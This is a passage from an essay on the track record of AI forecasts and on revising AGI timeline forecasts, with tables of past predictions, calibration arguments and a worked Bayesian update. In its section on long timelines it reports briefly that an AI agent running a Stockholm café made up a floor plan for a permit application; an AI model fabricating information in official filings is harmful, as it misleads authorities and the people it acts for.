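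Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said that AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some of its customers. If he meant Anthropic's own teams, the forecast was about a month late. Most listeners reasonably took it to mean code in general, and in that sense it was wrong. Even where it was right, it was a weak sign of how much work AI had taken over, because people still had to decide what to build and check the result.

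The fourth miss depends heavily on how the forecast is graded. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them. The AI Forecast Ledger graded this by jobs, and the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase shows that his advice was bad, but not whether AI could read scans better than radiologists by 2021, which was his forecast.

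One success in five is an unfair estimate of how often company leaders are right, because the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are often the boldest, and six of its 11 were still unresolved. Memorable successes are also a poor guide because they are selected too. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with being one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics, but with so many people making predictions, someone was likely to foresee it.

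### Test scores, revenue and the economy

The direction of the errors depends heavily on the kind of question.

| Kind of question | Example | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | MATH: 13% forecast, 50% actual | Too slow, with exceptions such as SWE-bench Verified |
| Revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic: superforecasters expected $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it was $100 billion by July | Too slow |
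| Use of AI at work | Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025: 4% forecast, 5.7% actual | Slightly too slow |
| GDP and employment | No large effect by 2026 | About right |
| Robotics and games | AI folding laundry by about 2021, in the 2016 survey | Too fast |
| Public concern | 2% forecast, about 0.6% actual | Too fast |

Revenue surprised even people who expected fast progress. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. However, Todd's prediction of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

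Revenue can grow fast while the economy barely changes. Revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3% of the US economy, and growing tenfold would bring it to only 3%. Forecasters who said GDP and employment would look normal were right, but that was the easiest forecast to make because it assumed no change, so their success is weak evidence that they will be right about the next ten years.

A forecaster who wants to correct for past errors should therefore not move every date earlier by the same amount. The record supports higher forecasts for test scores and revenue, but gives much less reason to expect robots or large changes in employment sooner than forecasters do now. Epoch AI thinks people forecast real-world effects less accurately partly because they had fewer measurements to extrapolate from, and recommends collecting more.

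### Intervals that are too narrow

Overconfidence can sometimes be detected before anyone knows the answer. In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 and requested a 90% interval for most answers. One question was what share of human competitors the best AI would beat in a major programming contest.

If the readers' intervals were well calibrated, about 90% of them would contain the right answer. But on the programming question, no possible answer lay inside more than half of the intervals, so Carlini (2025) concluded that at most half of the readers could be right. Any reader could have guaranteed being right by answering "between 0% and 100%". Carlini found similar overconfidence on the other questions.

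People were too sure in both directions. Some readers thought the leading AI company would almost certainly be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, while others expected tens of trillions. Some predicted that AI would at best place below the average competitor in the programming contest, a level Carlini thinks it had already passed.

If errors follow a bell curve, an interval that contains only half of the results has to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain 90% of them. Suppose a forecaster expects a time horizon of four hours and gives an interval of two to eight hours, one doubling either way. Widening it to 2.4 doublings either way gives about 45 minutes to 21 hours. A forecaster with this record of overconfidence ought to give the wider interval, even though it may seem too wide to be useful.

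Practice improves forecasting. For the 2024 MATH score, Steinhardt and the tournament's AI experts had almost the same median, about 80%. The experts were 95% sure that the score would be no higher than 95%, while Steinhardt put that limit at 97.5%. A year later, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that the score would pass the experts' limit and a 7% chance that it would pass Steinhardt's. The small difference between the two limits came mostly from Steinhardt's better sense of how wide an interval needs to be.

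### One fast period

Almost all these results come from 2021 to 2026, when AI progress was fast and accelerating. In such a period, anyone who always guesses high will look skilled. If progress had slowed in 2024, the same person would have come last, and Todd might have written that the superforecasters were right to be skeptical.

There are also fewer independent results than there seem to be. One better model raises scores on many tests at once, and ChatGPT alone reached five of the milestones in the AI Impacts survey. If n results all have a correlation of r with each other, they are worth about as much as

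n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Twenty results with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. Even at 0.2 they are worth about four.

A good record on short-range questions also doesn't show whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their views on the risk of a catastrophe by 2100. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

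## Combining the evidence and revising the forecast

Track records don't show whose long-range forecasts to trust, so a forecaster has to weigh several views and adjust the weights as new evidence arrives. As of December 2026, the best-known forecasts for AGI's arrival range from 2027 to 2050. Different definitions of AGI probably explain only a few years of that range. Most of it seems to come from disagreement about whether AI that excels on tests will soon do ordinary work equally well.

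### The forecasts standing in December 2026

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | November 2026 or later | A general AI system that passes four tests | Median April 2030 |
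| 80,000 Hours | October 2026 | AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people | Over 50% by 2035 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, on the same condition |

The spreads differ as much as the medians. LEAP's median expert puts the middle half of the probability between 2039 and 2065. In a slightly earlier 2026 reading, Metaculus forecasters put theirs between March 2028 and October 2036, so the two ranges don't overlap.

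The State of AI Report counts 33 of its 69 graded forecasts as correct, or 48%. This record doesn't justify giving "AGI 2027" a 48% chance, because most of the graded forecasts were about much smaller events, such as a new company raising money. The report bases its case on the speed of recent progress. Lee highlights one figure from it, Anthropic's estimate that the share of its model research led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

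### Why the dates differ so much

Metaculus's dates for "weakly general" AI and the full version are three years apart, which gives a rough idea of how much definitions matter to regular forecasters. Wording shifted the dates in the AI Impacts survey by far more, but those researchers had only minutes to think about their answers.

Views on how much AI will speed up research matter about as much. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, it moved its forecast for fully automated coding three to five years later, largely because the new model used a smaller speedup for the early stages.

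How much a forecaster trusts the trends matters most. LEAP's experts gave 2030 as their median date for AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours, 2.4 doublings above the 1.5 hours it had reached when the survey opened. Those doublings would take until September 2027 at METR's long-run pace and until early 2027 at the recent pace, so the experts expected slower progress than even the long-run trend implies.

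The experts then put AGI 20 years after that milestone. Subtracting one median from another isn't strictly valid, but 20 years is most of the difference between the LEAP and AI Futures Project forecasts. The experts evidently think that AI able to do a day's programming will still be far from able to do every desk job.

A reasonable guess is that definitions explain at most three of the 20-odd years between the two groups, and feedback three to five. The rest comes from how much each group expects measured progress to carry over to ordinary work and, to some extent, from timing. LEAP's panel answered before AI solved Navier–Stokes and before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

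### The case for long timelines

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for a slow transition in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their claim that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they stress that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

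In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that advanced AI could transform society, but they expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. Hospitals and courts, for example, can't reorganise each time a better model comes out.

This claim is mainly about AI's effects, so it is consistent with an early date for AGI if AGI is defined by ability. But it conflicts with a forecast that machines will do most paid work by 2030.

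Narayanan also argues, in a discussion with Cotra titled *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, that to get good at a job such as booking travel, AI has to run into real failures and learn from them. Developers have to wait for that data, and customers may not want AI to practise on them. Self-driving cars developed in much this way, but AI's mathematical ability did not, because AI could practise mathematics without customers.

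In a July 2026 keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argued that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example from AI that improves itself. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence that this exception may apply, though it doesn't show that the feedback loop can sustain itself.

Some people who expect AGI fairly soon also take long timelines seriously. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, lists four open questions that could delay it to the mid-2030s or later:

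- how many different skills AI needs before it can run AI research alone
- whether present methods can teach abilities such as original insight and learning from few examples
- how much training on work that computers can check improves work that they can't
- how far a shortage of chips would hold back research done by AI

Attempts to have AI run businesses show why the third question matters. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. By July 2026, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop's had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. The café's AI manager got through Swedish bureaucracy and hired two baristas, but it sometimes failed to order food and made up a floor plan for a permit application.

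Most new cafés run by people fail too, so the losses alone are weak evidence. Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business, allows a comparison over time. The best models made about $1,000 in mid-2025 and $10,000 a year later, while the test's designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. If the models' earnings kept growing tenfold a year, they would reach $60,000 in about nine months. But the simulation is partly a game with an odd winning strategy, and nobody has similar trend data for real shops. As Wiblin points out, no test yet shows whether AI is catching up on messy work or falling further behind.

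Later developments have weakened other arguments for long timelines. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, which could easily be right. But he also argued that agents were unreliable and that making models bigger was yielding diminishing returns. Coding agents then spread quickly, and Anthropic's unusually large Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's trend.

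The argument about institutions is strong for forecasts of AI's economic effects. For forecasts of AI's abilities, the better reason to keep a good deal of probability on late dates is that nobody has measured how well skill on tests carries over to ordinary work.

### From several methods to one spread

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. A forecaster who can't decide between them doesn't need one. It is enough to take a single event, work out a spread of dates under each view, and average the probabilities. If the views have weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the chance of the event by year y is

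P(y) = w₁P₁(y) + w₂P₂(y) + w₃P₃(y)

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project combined its three methods for forecasting when an Automated Coder will arrive. It gave the most weight to coding uplift, its preferred method, but kept some weight on time horizons because they are easier to measure.

The three methods gave Daniel Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. A slight increase is about right, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and they all use the same model of how AI research speeds up. The authors also admit that they may have unconsciously preferred inputs that confirmed their existing views.

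Each author then adjusted the result by hand. Eli Lifland moved it later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had also chosen a later date in 2025, when the group's earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone. He said 2030, which he now thinks was closer. Brendan Halstead's model gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this overconfident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland and colleagues ended up with the following dates for an Automated Coder.

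| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are only about two years apart, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart. They disagree much more about how long AGI would take if it doesn't arrive early than about how likely it is to arrive early.

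### One update, worked through

Suppose a cautious forecaster assigns a 60% probability to a slow trend, in which time horizons double every seven months, 30% to a fast trend, in which they double every four months, and 10% to an accelerating trend, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. The forecaster decides to check OpenAI's 80% time horizon on delegated work in October 2027. It was about 12 minutes a year earlier.

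The forecaster first writes down how likely a result of two hours or more would be in each scenario. It would be very surprising on the slow trend (5%). It is more likely on the fast trend (30%), though real work may lag behind the tests, and most likely under acceleration (50%). If the result does come in at two hours or more, the new weight of each scenario is

new weight = old weight × likelihood / total of these products

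| Scenario | Old weight | Likelihood | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow trend | 60% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 18% |
| Fast trend | 30% | 0.3 | 0.09 | 53% |
| Acceleration | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 29% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.17 | 100% |

Acceleration predicted the result best, but the fast trend ends up ahead because it started with three times the weight.

To turn the weights into dates, the forecaster needs to estimate the probability of AGI by each year in each scenario. The figures in the first three columns below are invented for illustration.

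| AGI by the end of | Slow trend | Fast trend | Acceleration | Forecast before | After two hours or more | After less than two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5% | 30% | 70% | 19% | 37% | 15% |
| 2035 | 25% | 65% | 85% | 43% | 64% | 39% |
| 2050 | 65% | 85% | 92% | 74% | 84% | 72% |

If the probability is spread evenly between the years shown, this one observation moves the median from 2039 to 2033. There is still a 16% chance that AGI will arrive after 2050.

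Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose METR reports a high time horizon in the same month, thanks to the same new model. Once the first result is known, the second is likely in every scenario and should change the weights very little. Applying the three likelihoods again would give 3%, 50% and 47%, which nearly rules out the slow trend.

A forecast should change only when the evidence differs from what the forecaster expected. In July 2026 Wiblin went through the year's evidence and compared each item with what he had expected. METR's four-month doubling was impressive, but he had expected it, so it did not change his forecast. Five other developments, including the growth of AI revenue and the arrival of useful agents, moved his date for AGI earlier, and AI's trouble with messy work moved it later. Overall, the date moved about a year earlier.

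One of the five only corrected a mistake from January, when Wiblin argued that AI was improving largely by thinking for longer, at a rising cost that might make it uneconomical. Redwood Research then found that the cost of using AI to complete METR's tasks had stayed around 3% of what a person would charge, even as the tasks got longer.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its mind

The AI Futures Project publishes its revisions and the reasons for them. The dates in headlines about its forecasts went from 2027 to about 2031 and back, but they were for different events.

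| Date | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The main events of *AI 2027* | 2028 | Early 2030s | First published forecast |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model with smaller early speed-ups from AI |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and better coding agents |
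| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods that gave similar dates |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced the model behind the December forecast. The delay of three to five years was the difference between the outputs of the old and new models. Lifland's forecast moved by only about two years, because he had never fully believed the old model. One reader commented that they trusted the group less after the slip from 2027 to 2031. But Kokotajlo explained in a reply on the AI Futures Project post that the authors' medians had been later than 2027 from the start.

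In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three work years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a simple extrapolation from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, reaching three work years takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at 5.5 months each. Reaching one work year takes 10.4 doublings, or 42 months at 4 months each. The faster doubling accounts for about two-thirds of this 24-month difference. Kokotajlo's actual median moved less, by about 18 months.

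The August revision was small, and some of it may have come from a change in assumptions rather than from evidence. Until then the authors had not agreed on whether to allow for governments or companies slowing AI down. From August, all their dates assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

The November forecast was a much bigger change than the return to 2027 suggests. In August, Kokotajlo gave an even chance of an Automated Coder by November 2027. He and his colleagues now expect the more demanding milestone in about the same year. Lifland moved further, since in August he gave an even chance of an Automated Coder only by January 2030.

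### What a run of revisions means

A forecaster who knows that next month's news will raise their probability should raise it now. In the worked example, the chance of a result of two hours or more is 17%, the total of the products. The probability of AGI by 2030 will therefore rise to 37% with a chance of 17%, or fall to 15% with a chance of 83%. The average is

0.17 × 37% + 0.83 × 15% ≈ 19%

which is the forecast the forecaster started with. A small move down is more likely than a large move up, but the two balance exactly. In this sense, good forecasters can't predict which way their next revision will go.

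This rule holds for the probability of AGI by a fixed date, but not for the median arrival date, which moves steadily later for a forecaster who gives AGI the same chance every year.

A forecaster whose probability moves in the same direction many times in a row may be reacting too slowly. Suppose the evidence justifies moving from 20% to 50%, but the forecaster closes only a third of the remaining gap each quarter. The published figures will be 30%, 37%, 41% and 44%, and any reader can guess the next one. Todd's forecasts halfway between two trends had a similar fault.

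The AI Futures Project's last three revisions all moved its forecast earlier. Three coin tosses land the same way a quarter of the time, so the run alone is weak evidence of a bias. The reasons for the revisions are more informative, because in both April and November the project found that progress had been faster than it had assumed.

Forecasters can also err by moving back and forth. The median Metaculus forecast was April 2030 in early 2025, October 2033 by October 2025, and April 2030 again by late 2026. Wiblin recalls that people were gloomy about AI in the autumn of 2025 because GPT-5 had disappointed them, although it was right on the existing trend. A forecaster who had followed the trend rather than the mood would have had little reason to push the date back by three years.

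A forecaster can test whether their revisions are reactions to noise. If p is the probability of an event and each revision is justified, the squares of the revisions should add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p), which measures the remaining uncertainty. Someone who goes from 50% to 30% and back twice has squared revisions totalling 0.16 (4 × 0.2²), but p(1 − p) is still 0.25. One such series could be bad luck, but if it happens regularly, the forecaster is reacting to noise.

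A group's average forecast can also change much less than its members' individual forecasts. LEAP asked 264 people twice, nine months apart, to rate on a ten-level scale how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 levels. Among all participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level.

### Checks before publishing a forecast

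A forecast should have a long tail of late dates, because progress will probably slow down if AGI hasn't arrived by about 2030. For this reason, the AI Futures Project says that news pointing to a later date could increase its uncertainty, although it expects new data to reduce that uncertainty on average.

Forecasters should also state the conditions on their forecasts. The November dates from Lifland and colleagues are conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 on that condition, and thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown big enough to prevent it by then. The overall chance is then 40% (0.8 × 0.5), which can be compared with unconditional forecasts such as those on Metaculus.

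It helps to record whether each revision came from new evidence, a new definition, a new condition or a corrected mistake. Readers could then see that the AI Futures Project's November revision came mostly from new evidence, and its August revision partly from a new condition.

Finally, forecasters should write down in advance what would change their minds. For a forecast made now, the list for the end of 2027 might look like this.

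| What to check | Would move AGI earlier | Would move AGI later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 80% horizon on delegated work | Two hours or more | Under 40 minutes |
| Assessments like METR's at other AI companies | AI makes progress at least twice as fast | AI makes little difference |
| Record scores on the public ECI | Rising much faster than 15 points a year | Back to about 8 points a year |
| Shops and cafés run by AI | Making a profit against human competitors | Still losing money with much better models |

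Wiblin has already committed to the last of these, saying that a profit would be a very big update for him. Writing down how likely each result is in each scenario is better still, because it fixes the size of the revision before anyone knows the result.
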